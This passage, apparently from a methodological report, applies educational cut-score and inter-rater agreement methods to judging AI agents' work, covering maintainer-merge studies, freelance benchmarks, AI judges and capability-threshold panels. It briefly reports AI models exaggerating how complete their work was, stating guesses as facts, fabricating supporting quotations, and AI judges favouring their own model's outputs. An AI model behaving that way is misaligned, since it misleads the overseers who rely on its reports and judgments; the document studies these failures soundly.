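The published standard error for the adjusted gap is 2.7 points, but it was calculated as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 human changes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 82%. Dividing by those two values would give gaps of about 16 and 30 points. So the gap is real, but its size is much less certain than the standard error implies. Adding a few dozen human changes would have improved the estimate more than adding the same number of AI changes.

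Maintainers rejected some work that had passed the tests because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some because it broke other parts of the program, and some because it did not fix the reported problem. Better tests could have caught the last two kinds of failure, but wordiness and ignored conventions are harder to test for. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 did much worse than the Anthropic models in the study.

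The choice of grader also changes a model's time horizon, a common measure of ability. The time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. Researchers find it with a logistic regression of success on task length, much as a body-of-work panel finds a cut score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by tests and 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. Both figures are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark take people similar amounts of time, but a large difference remains.

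Each agent submitted one attempt and got no feedback, whereas the human programmers had usually revised their changes after maintainers commented on them. The study therefore does not compare AI and human programmers under equal conditions, and the researchers do not conclude that agents are incapable of mergeable work. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The researchers still consider test-based benchmarks one useful piece of evidence. They found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when they included only the best model at each date.

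### Writing the maintainers' standard down

Maintainers take a long time to read every change, and they may judge differently from one day to the next. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their requirements in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version of the benchmark. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each one. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

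This combines conjunctive and compensatory scoring, as the nursing committee's IELTS requirements did. An output must pass every blocker, but good style can make up for weak type checking.

Programs check most of the criteria. Some run ordinary tests, and some limit which files the agent may change. Others run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes on the faulty code would not have detected the fault. A language model judges matters such as readability against the maintainer's written instructions.

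A blocker can catch a fault that a test of behavior misses. In one task, all of a program's warnings had to go through a single new function, and the maintainer had made correct handling of warnings several lines long a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of these warnings through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same either way, so the code would pass a test of its output. But if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

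Cognition raised the standard in October 2026. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria, and puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, and the models that did worse on version 1.1 lost the most points.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
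|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The share of mergeable changes must be at least as high as the score, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria. If passing changes earned 90% of the points on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 51% passed. The scores also fell between versions because the tasks became larger and the criteria stricter, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

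Version 2.0 may also be stricter than maintainers are in practice. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because an audit found a subtle flaw. To adjust the scores for strictness as the March study did, evaluators would need to judge the originally merged changes by the same criteria.

### Accepting a freelancer's work

Most work outside software has a client but no maintainers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product.

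The researchers first tried a detailed scoring guide for each project. They dropped it because an agent's work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Evaluators now compare the agent's whole product with the freelancer's and choose one of three ratings. The lowest means a reasonable client would reject the work, the middle means it is acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, and the highest means it is better than the freelancer's. Three people rate each product independently, and the majority decides. Evaluators take about 11 minutes on average.

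In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Across all agents, evaluators found that 46% of products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different in each view (a product could have several faults). The newest results from Scale Labs, which helped create the index, are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, the top two agents differ by one acceptable product, 51 to 50.

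The rise comes partly from better models and partly from the help agents now get during testing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that evaluators now give agents up to 24 hours, a full set of professional software, and a second agent that critiques the work until it approves or the budget runs out. With this help, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

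One of its examples shows why evaluators need to open the files. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

The center also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the new one. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. Like the readers from different American states, the judge and the human evaluators applied different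 standards even though their rankings were similar.

Partial credit can hide this kind of difference too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and research planning, the leading models averaged 65% on the scoring guides. Users might have to finish every product themselves if a model earned 65% on each task, but they could accept about two products in three if it earned full marks on 65% of the tasks and nothing on the rest.

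The freelancers' work gives the evaluators a common reference, but it also raises the standard, because a client might accept a logo slightly worse than the freelancer's. The three ratings have no clear place for such a logo, since the middle one requires it to be both acceptable and as good as the freelancer's. The freelancers' products are also probably better than average, because the researchers kept only 240 of about 550 projects after checking their quality and suitability. Researchers could measure the effect by hiring a second freelancer for some projects and including that person's work among the agents' without telling the evaluators.

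### Where acceptable work begins

Deciding whether a product "would be accepted" is a holistic judgment with two levels. The cut score lies wherever the reviewer thinks acceptable work begins. The descriptions of the upper level are very short (mergeable, or good enough for a reasonable client), so reviewers have to supply the rest of the standard themselves or get it from their instructions. In the August 2025 study, missing tests were enough to reject a change, and all four changes that passed the hidden tests had this fault. In the March 2026 study, the researchers told maintainers to ignore missing tests.

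The adjusted gap between test scores and acceptance in the March study was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between scikit-learn and pytest, as their standard errors are only about 5 points each. But pytest and Sphinx each had one maintainer, so the results can't show whether the pytest maintainer was stricter or the agents' work on pytest was worse.

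The same study shows more directly how results differ when the same work is judged by a different standard. Maintainers had also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, so the researchers could count any change rated above 80% as a success. The published figures imply these results for changes that had passed the tests.

| Standard | Human changes that met it | AI changes that met it | AI share divided by human share |
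|---|---|---|---|
| Would merge | 68% | 39% | 58% |
| More than 80% of the way | about 85% | about 59% | about 69% |

The researchers describe the adjusted results under the two standards as very similar, but these figures suggest that the agents do somewhat better under the lower one. Dividing by the human share would completely remove the effect of strictness if maintainers rejected a fixed proportion of good work at random. It does not if maintainers apply a cut score and AI changes tend to score lower than human ones. Lowering the cut score then passes more AI changes than human ones, because more AI changes were just below it.

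Using an acceptance rate to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold would require a stated standard for acceptance and a comparison with human work. For example, if reviewers accept 39% of a model's work, the model is much closer to human performance if they accept 45% of human work than if they accept 90%.

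## How far judges agree about AI agents' work

An acceptance rate for an AI model's work means little if another reviewer would have decided differently. Two projects in METR's studies had only one maintainer as reviewer, so the studies can't show whether a second would have agreed. Other evaluations had two or more judges assess the same outputs, but many report only the raw percentage of agreement, which can be misleading.

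### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that two judges give the same verdict. Judges who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they choose the few outputs they accept at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

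As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance

For unordered categories, the two are nearly equal. For ordered levels, alpha can count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Caban (2026) explains in *Measurement Without Validity* that alpha also allows for missing judgments and any number of judges. These invented examples each have two judges and 100 outputs.

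| Verdicts | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, each judge accepts 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accept or reject, each judge accepts 7 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Four levels used equally, 40 disagreements of one level | 60% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Four levels used equally, 40 disagreements of three levels | 60% | 0.47 | −0.43 |

In the second row, chance alone would produce 87% agreement, so 90% is only three points better than chance. In the last two rows, kappa weights all disagreements equally, while alpha weights a gap of three levels nine times as heavily as a gap of one. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic corrected for chance, so readers often have to work out the chance level themselves.

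### Experts comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabeled finished products, some made by a person and some by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

An expert's judgment scores 1 if they preferred the model's product, 0 if they preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 when one calls a tie and the other has a preference. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%.

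Patwardhan and colleagues don't give a chance level. If a model wins a share w of comparisons, ties a share t and loses a share l, chance agreement is

1 − 2wl − t(1 − t)

The agreement expected by chance is never below 50%, so the corrected agreement is at most (70.8 − 50)/50, or about 0.42. If a model won 38% of its comparisons, tied 10% and lost 52%, the chance level would be 51%. If it won 10%, tied 5% and lost 85%, the chance level would be 78%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and say this is because those models' work is easier to tell from a person's. Part of that pattern would appear even if the experts judged at random in the same proportions.

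They also say that kappa and alpha are less suitable because the experts gave ordered scores. That is a fair objection to ordinary kappa, but alpha has a version for ordered scores.

An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the agreement between experts. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader exceeded chance by 15.7 points and the experts by 20.8, so the grader's margin was about three-quarters of the experts'. That fraction is smaller if chance agreement is higher. The grader agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own output.

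A grader could also agree with a single expert more than 71% of the time. If each expert independently gives the consensus verdict 82% of the time, two experts will agree about 70% of the time, but a grader that always gave the consensus verdict would match a single expert 82% of the time.

### Judging research proposals

Experts agreed much less about research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated figure for other researchers was 77%.

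Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so their measure is easier to interpret than an education panel's agreement after discussion.

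Agreement across all judgments was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues credit the increase from 53% to 68% to the combination of discussion and filtering by confidence. But agreement did not rise across all judgments, and with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the rise among confident judgments could be due to chance.

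The benchmark then keeps only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases and excludes the work near a boundary, which matters most for a cut score.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or both found it confusing. In another 23%, they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work more widely. In 21%, they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. More careful reading could fix the first problem, and a fuller level description could fix the last. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

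A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested all scored within that range.

### Narrow questions and broad ones

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts checked AI responses to physical hazards, including whether each response identified the source of the risk. Their kappas on the separate checks ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. About half the responses passed overall, so chance agreement on the overall verdict would be about 50%.

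Choosing among three categories gave judges more room to disagree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product-operations professionals from the internet industry, both familiar with using mobile apps, reviewed what AI agents did on a phone. They saw the instruction, the earlier interaction, a screenshot and the agent's output, and classified each output as safe, unsafe or a failure of ability, such as pressing the wrong button. They agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75, which implies that they would have agreed on about 40% by chance.

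Agreement was far lower in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). A non-expert and a professional annotation team classified 90 items from an astronomy pilot, using only paper abstracts. They agreed on 41% to 44% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.17, which implies that they would have agreed on about 30% by chance. The paper proposes using fewer labels and defining them by conditions that people can check. Caban cites a worse case, in which three certified psychiatrists rating AI responses about mental health reached an alpha of −0.20.

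Narrow questions are a likely reason for the higher agreement, because a broad question leaves more of the standard up to each judge, but these studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Breaking a holistic judgment into narrow checks can also let poor work pass. The Remote Labor Index team found poor work that satisfied every item in its scoring guides.

### Three AI judges and a written scale

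*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure close to holistic scoring, with AI models as the judges. Nine models each attempted 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific research assistant, producing 1,602 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.5 each scored every run. The judges saw the request, the final answer, a digest of the transcript listing each tool call and error, and the files the agent had produced.

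The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, and a separate holistic score for the run. Written anchors describe five points on each scale. For scientific accuracy, the anchors are:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fabricated or fundamentally wrong |
| 3 | Material errors, such as the wrong method |
| 5 | Broadly plausible, with unchecked assumptions or minor errors |
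| 8 | Sound, with imprecision that would not change the conclusions |
| 10 | Accurate and defensible throughout |

In general, an 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits, so the scale has a built-in cut score.

The judges largely agreed on the order of the nine models. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.955, compared with an average of 0.33 for three judges ranking at random. For individual runs, the rank correlation between judges averaged 0.83, compared with 0 by chance. But the anchors did not make the judges equally strict. GPT-5.6 Sol's holistic scores averaged 5.37, while Grok's averaged 6.24 and Qwen's 6.38. Grok and Qwen each gave two models an average of at least 8, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave no model an average that high. The judges' scores differed most on scientific accuracy, by 1.47 points on average.

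The judges also decided whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up. All three said yes for 307 runs, two for 335, one for 225, and none for 735. Two judges chosen at random therefore agreed 77% of the time. Since 38% of all verdicts were yes, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.50.

That average combines pairs of judges that agreed to very different degrees. Cohen's kappa is 0.72 for Qwen and Grok, 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok, and 0.37 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a yes to 22% of runs and Qwen to 49%. No person scored any of the runs, so Brueckner and colleagues could not tell which judge came closest to a scientist's standard.

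No published study appears to have measured how well people agree when they read complete transcripts of long agentic tasks and sort them into several ordered levels. The GDPval experts compared finished products, and the K-Bench judges were AI models reading a digest. Caban cites a study, AgentProcessBench, that used three ordered labels and reached a kappa of 0.77, but its labels apply to an agent's individual steps. A panel sorting whole transcripts might agree more than that or much less.

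### Kappa and the standard error of a cut score

Even if somebody measured that kappa, we could not compare it with the standard error of an education panel's cut score. Suppose outputs have scores from 0 to 100, and each judge accepts everything above a personal boundary. If the boundaries average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a panel of 25 such judges would set a cut score with a standard error of 10/√25, or 2 points.

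Two of these judges will agree on about 89% of the outputs if the outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (kappa 0.77), but on only 59% if they are spread evenly from 40 to 60 (kappa 0.18). The judges and the standard error are the same in both cases. A panel of 100 judges would halve the standard error without changing either kappa.

Kappa measures agreement about single outputs and depends heavily on which outputs staff select, whereas the standard error measures how precisely the panel has located its cut score. The 2012 writing panels could therefore have kappas below 0.4 and still produce fairly stable cut scores. Kappa matters more when one verdict can trigger action, such as when a single output might demonstrate a dangerous ability, and the standard error matters more when staff combine many verdicts to set a cut score.

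### Borrowed cut-offs for reliability

Researchers often interpret kappa with the Landis–Koch scale, which labels values above 0.41 "moderate" and those above 0.61 "substantial". Caban argues that this scale, developed for human raters in behavioral science, has "no special authority" in AI evaluation. The invented panel supports this argument, because the same judges' agreement would count as "substantial" on one set of outputs and fall below even "fair" (0.21) on the other. Any fixed cut-off for kappa has this problem, in education as much as in AI.

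Caban nevertheless proposes new thresholds: an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The first and last match Krippendorff's guidance for content analysis, so they are borrowed too. Caban does not derive any of the three from the harm a wrong decision would do. Requiring more reliability when more is at stake is sensible, but the particular numbers are conventions.

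Caban's own survey shows that a result with an alpha below the cut-off can still be useful. Caban and three AI raters judged whether each of the 55 papers had used a suitable statistic, with an alpha of 0.54. Caban therefore reports the four raters' estimates of misuse as a range, from 61% to 84%, and bases the main argument on the simpler finding that 26 papers had no corrected statistic. The raters agreed much more about which statistic a paper reported, with an alpha of 0.83.

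An evaluator could instead ask how often the judges' disagreements would change the decision. Suppose a rule required satisfactory work on at least 45% of the K-Bench runs. Qwen's verdicts would meet that requirement (49%) but Grok's would not (42%), even though this pair of judges had the highest kappa. Two judges with a lower kappa but equal acceptance rates would always lead to the same decision under this rule.

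### What AI judges add

AI judges make repeated judgment affordable. The 4,806 K-Bench assessments cost $997, about 21 cents each, and took about two minutes each. Evaluators can therefore have every output judged several times and test whether the order or the wording of the instructions changes the result.

AI judges can also be very consistent. When Caban's AI raters identified the statistic in each paper five times, they gave stable answers 95% to 100% of the time. But 8% to 10% of the quotations they offered as evidence were not in the papers. AI judges may be less consistent on harder judgments. In Baig and colleagues' test, reversing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability of preferring one by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which can cancel that effect.

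Averaging does not remove errors that judges share. Suppose each judge's score has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.6. The error in the average of n judges then has variance

0.6 + 0.4/n

The standard deviation of the error in the judges' average score is 0.86 points with three judges and still 0.78 with 100. If the judges' errors were independent, 100 judges would reduce it to 0.1.

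AI judges seem to share some errors. They gave too much weight to how well a research proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. In the astronomy pilot, kappas between AI models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, and every pair of models agreed more than any person and model did. The models may have read more carefully than the people, but they may also have made the same mistakes as each other.

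Majority voting has a similar weakness. In 311 of the 335 cases where two K-Bench judges accepted a run and one rejected it, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge that rejected it. The majority vote in these cases mostly reflected a standard shared by the other two judges, which could be wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and one of the models under test. Brueckner and colleagues took the difference between a judge's average score for its own runs and its average score for other models' runs, then subtracted the same difference in the other judges' scores. The remaining advantage was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice its lead over the second-placed model, but only 0.11 for Grok.

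Combining several AI judges can produce less agreement with people than using one. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which a group of three models had a kappa of 0.43 with human annotators, while a single small model reached 0.57. The two human annotators reached 0.84 with each other. Gurram could measure the group's worse performance only because people had judged the same outputs, since agreement among the three models could not have revealed it.

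## Could a work-sample panel anchor an AI capability determination?

Developers already rely partly on overall judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two ways a model can reach the company's threshold for automated AI research. The model could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research.

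Automated tests no longer help much with this decision. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Judgments that developers already use

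Four evaluations from 2026 show who makes these judgments and what question they answer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* documents the earliest, for Claude Opus 4.6. The online notes *Autonomy Threat Models* summarize the one for Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) made the latest judgment itself, using its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

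| Model | Judges | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 Anthropic staff | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools? | After follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50% and 1 gave no direct answer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 people in an internal survey | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | 1 thought so |
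| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic staff, number not published | Could the model substitute for the company's researchers and engineers? | Not close, especially for senior staff |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Could the model fully automate AI research? | Unlikely, but METR was uncertain |

The Opus 4.6 survey was the main basis for Anthropic's determination. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and 5 of the 16 staff initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that this counted a missing answer as a no.

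Education panelists also change their minds after discussion, but both strict and lenient panelists take part, so the cut score can rise or fall. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so the result could move in only one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on staff, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

The lowest option also combined very different opinions. Someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. METR recommends letting staff enter any percentage, surveying more of them and reporting how long each had used the model. It also recommends neutral wording, because one table in the survey referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The sample was also small. If 18% of all staff disagreed with the 15 surveyed, even a random sample of that size would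 include no dissenters about 5% of the time.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

Anthropic surveyed staff again for Mythos Preview in April 2026. By September, its main reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work. Anthropic lists general weaknesses, such as stating guesses as facts, exaggerating how complete the work was and ignoring important instructions, but quotes no examples. Daily use covers far more work than a panel could read, but outsiders can't check the staff's impressions or tell from them whether another group of researchers would reach the same conclusion. Staff may also misjudge how a model affects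 their own work. In the April survey, they estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and METR suspects that this estimate was too high.

Anthropic's tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons come closer to a panel with written level descriptions. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. The biology experts' median was 2. Because each expert rated a scenario developed with the model, it's unclear from the ratings how much of the disagreement came from the experts and how much from the work. A body-of-work panel avoids this problem because its members read the same samples.

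Anthropic also published a comparison of long research plans. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Independent graders scored the plant disease specialists' plans slightly higher overall, but couldn't reliably tell them from the others. Five plans are weak evidence of where expert-level work begins.

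Two organizations can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A panel could not settle whether AI research had accelerated dramatically, because that depends on the pace of a whole company's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week study of this question at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained doubling caused by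 AI, so whether it is met could depend on the choice of analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A panel is better suited to the substitution condition. If its tasks contain no company secrets, outsiders can read the same work and repeat the exercise.

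### A design for week-long engineering tasks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can complete, without help, research engineering tasks that would each take an experienced person about a week. This design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Evaluators have already used a problem of roughly this length. According to *METR*, another page of the same online notes, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights Mythos Preview found.

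The panel uses three levels.

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Partial | Some parts work, but the main result is missing or wrong |
| Assisted | The main result is usable after an experienced engineer corrects a decision, repeats an experiment or finishes a missing part |
| Independent | A team leader could use the result after no more review than a competent colleague's work normally gets, and the evidence supports the claims in the report |

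The capability threshold lies between Assisted and Independent. The description of Independent mentions normal review so that panelists don't expect more of a model than they would of a person.

Staff choose 10 tasks and collect more finished work than they need, from five models and from human professionals. Scorers who are not on the panel score all of it from 0 to 100. For each task, staff select five work samples with scores near 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which gives 50 samples. The selection includes uneven work, such as a brilliant program with a careless report. If people produce 20 of the samples and spend a 40-hour week on each, those 20 alone take 800 hours.

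Each sample contains the product and a record of how the person or model produced it. Staff remove names, put the reports and records in a common format, and present the samples in random order without scores. Panelists may still recognize a model's style, so they record whether they think a person or an AI did the work. If the levels they assign depend more on this guess than on the sample's score, the blinding has failed.

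Two panels of 14 engineers judge the same samples. The developer recruits one panel and an outside evaluator recruits the other. The panels have separate facilitators and practice on different examples, because examples can change how people understand a level description. Panelists first classify every sample alone, then discuss some of them and revise. Staff keep the original and revised classifications and don't let the panels communicate until both have finished.

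This would change an outside evaluator's role. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### From invented judgments to a decision

Each panel makes 140 judgments at each score, because 14 panelists read 10 samples. These are the invented numbers of "Independent" classifications.

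| Score | Panel A, out of 140 | Panel B, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 4 |
| 50 | 28 | 13 |
| 60 | 70 | 42 |
| 70 | 112 | 89 |
| 80 | 133 | 123 |

Logistic regression gives these curves and cut scores:

Panel A: ln(p/(1 − p)) = −8.61 + 0.1434 × score, so the cut score is 8.61/0.1434 = 60.0

Panel B: ln(p/(1 − p)) = −9.25 + 0.1401 × score, so the cut score is 9.25/0.1401 = 66.0

The average is 63. Suppose the individual panelists' cut scores have a standard deviation of 8 within each panel. Each panel's cut score then has a standard error of 8/√14, or 2.1 points, compared with about 0.7 if staff treated all the judgments as independent. Two panels with a standard error of 2.1 would typically differ by 2.1 × √2, or 3.0 points, but these differ by 6. This could be chance, or the different facilitators and practice examples could have moved one panel up or the other down.

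The average has a standard error of 6/2 = 3 points when calculated from the difference between the panels, and 8/√28 = 1.5 points when calculated from the spread of all 28 panelists. The developer should use the larger figure, because the smaller one is valid only if nothing about a panel affects all its members. Two panels give only a rough estimate, and adding a third would be the best way to improve it.

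Because the cut score applies to one piece of work and the determination is about a model, the developer also has to decide how often a model must produce Independent work. Suppose it decides in advance that half of the runs is enough. Each new model attempts each of the 10 tasks four times, and the scorers mark all 40 runs without calling the panel back. Staff count the runs that reach the cut score, then repeat the count with the cut score two standard errors lower and two standard errors higher to allow for error in it.

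| Score required | Model X, runs out of 40 | Model Y, runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 15 | 25 |
| 63 | 11 | 18 |
| 69 | 7 | 12 |

Model X falls short of 20 runs at all three cut scores, so the uncertainty about the cut score does not affect the decision. Model Y falls short at 63 but not at 57. The developer could test Model Y on more tasks or treat it as having reached the threshold. The second option is more cautious and seems right for a dangerous ability.

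Model Y's success rate of 45% is uncertain as well. Its standard error is about 8 percentage points if the 40 runs are independent. If the four runs on a task always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 10 observations, and the standard error is about 16 points. New tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than extra runs on the old ones.

The panel can't determine whether half is the right requirement. Professionals' results can help with that choice, provided staff count every attempt, not just those selected for the panel. If professionals produce Independent work 70% of the time, a 90% requirement would hold the AI agent to a higher standard than professionals meet.

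### Scores that do not depend on the panel

The regression works only if someone other than the panelists scores the samples. Otherwise, a panelist's general opinion of a sample could influence both the score and the level, as it may have done in New Hampshire.

CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, shows one way to get independent scores. A model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another AI model then grades the answer against the known cause.

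However, independent scores can conflict with overall judgment. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's impression was that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that shorter investigations may explain the lower score. If a panel often preferred lower-scoring work, the regression curve would be flatter and the cut score less meaningful.

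CoBench also already has something like a cut score. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. This is similar to an Angoff estimate, because Anthropic had to predict the score of a model nobody had seen. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi gives results for what appears to be the same test: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2.

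A panel could check the 85% figure by classifying sets of answers with known scores, including some from engineers who had never worked on the problems. If the panel judged that answers with a score of 70% were as good as a competent colleague's, 85% would be too high. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a panel's cut score on CoBench would cover only that part.

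Open-ended work may have no known answer to grade against. Scores on different tasks may also not be comparable, since a 63 on an easy task could reflect worse work than a 63 on a hard one. The best remedy for both problems is to have a separate group of engineers compare work samples in pairs. If 10 engineers each read 10 samples, with overlap between their sets, at three hours per sample, the reading takes 300 hours and allows up to 450 comparisons.

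This would make each new model more expensive to test, because engineers would have to compare its runs with the existing samples to score them. It may also be hard to judge whether a good solution to one task is better than a good solution to a very different task.

### When no model's work is good enough

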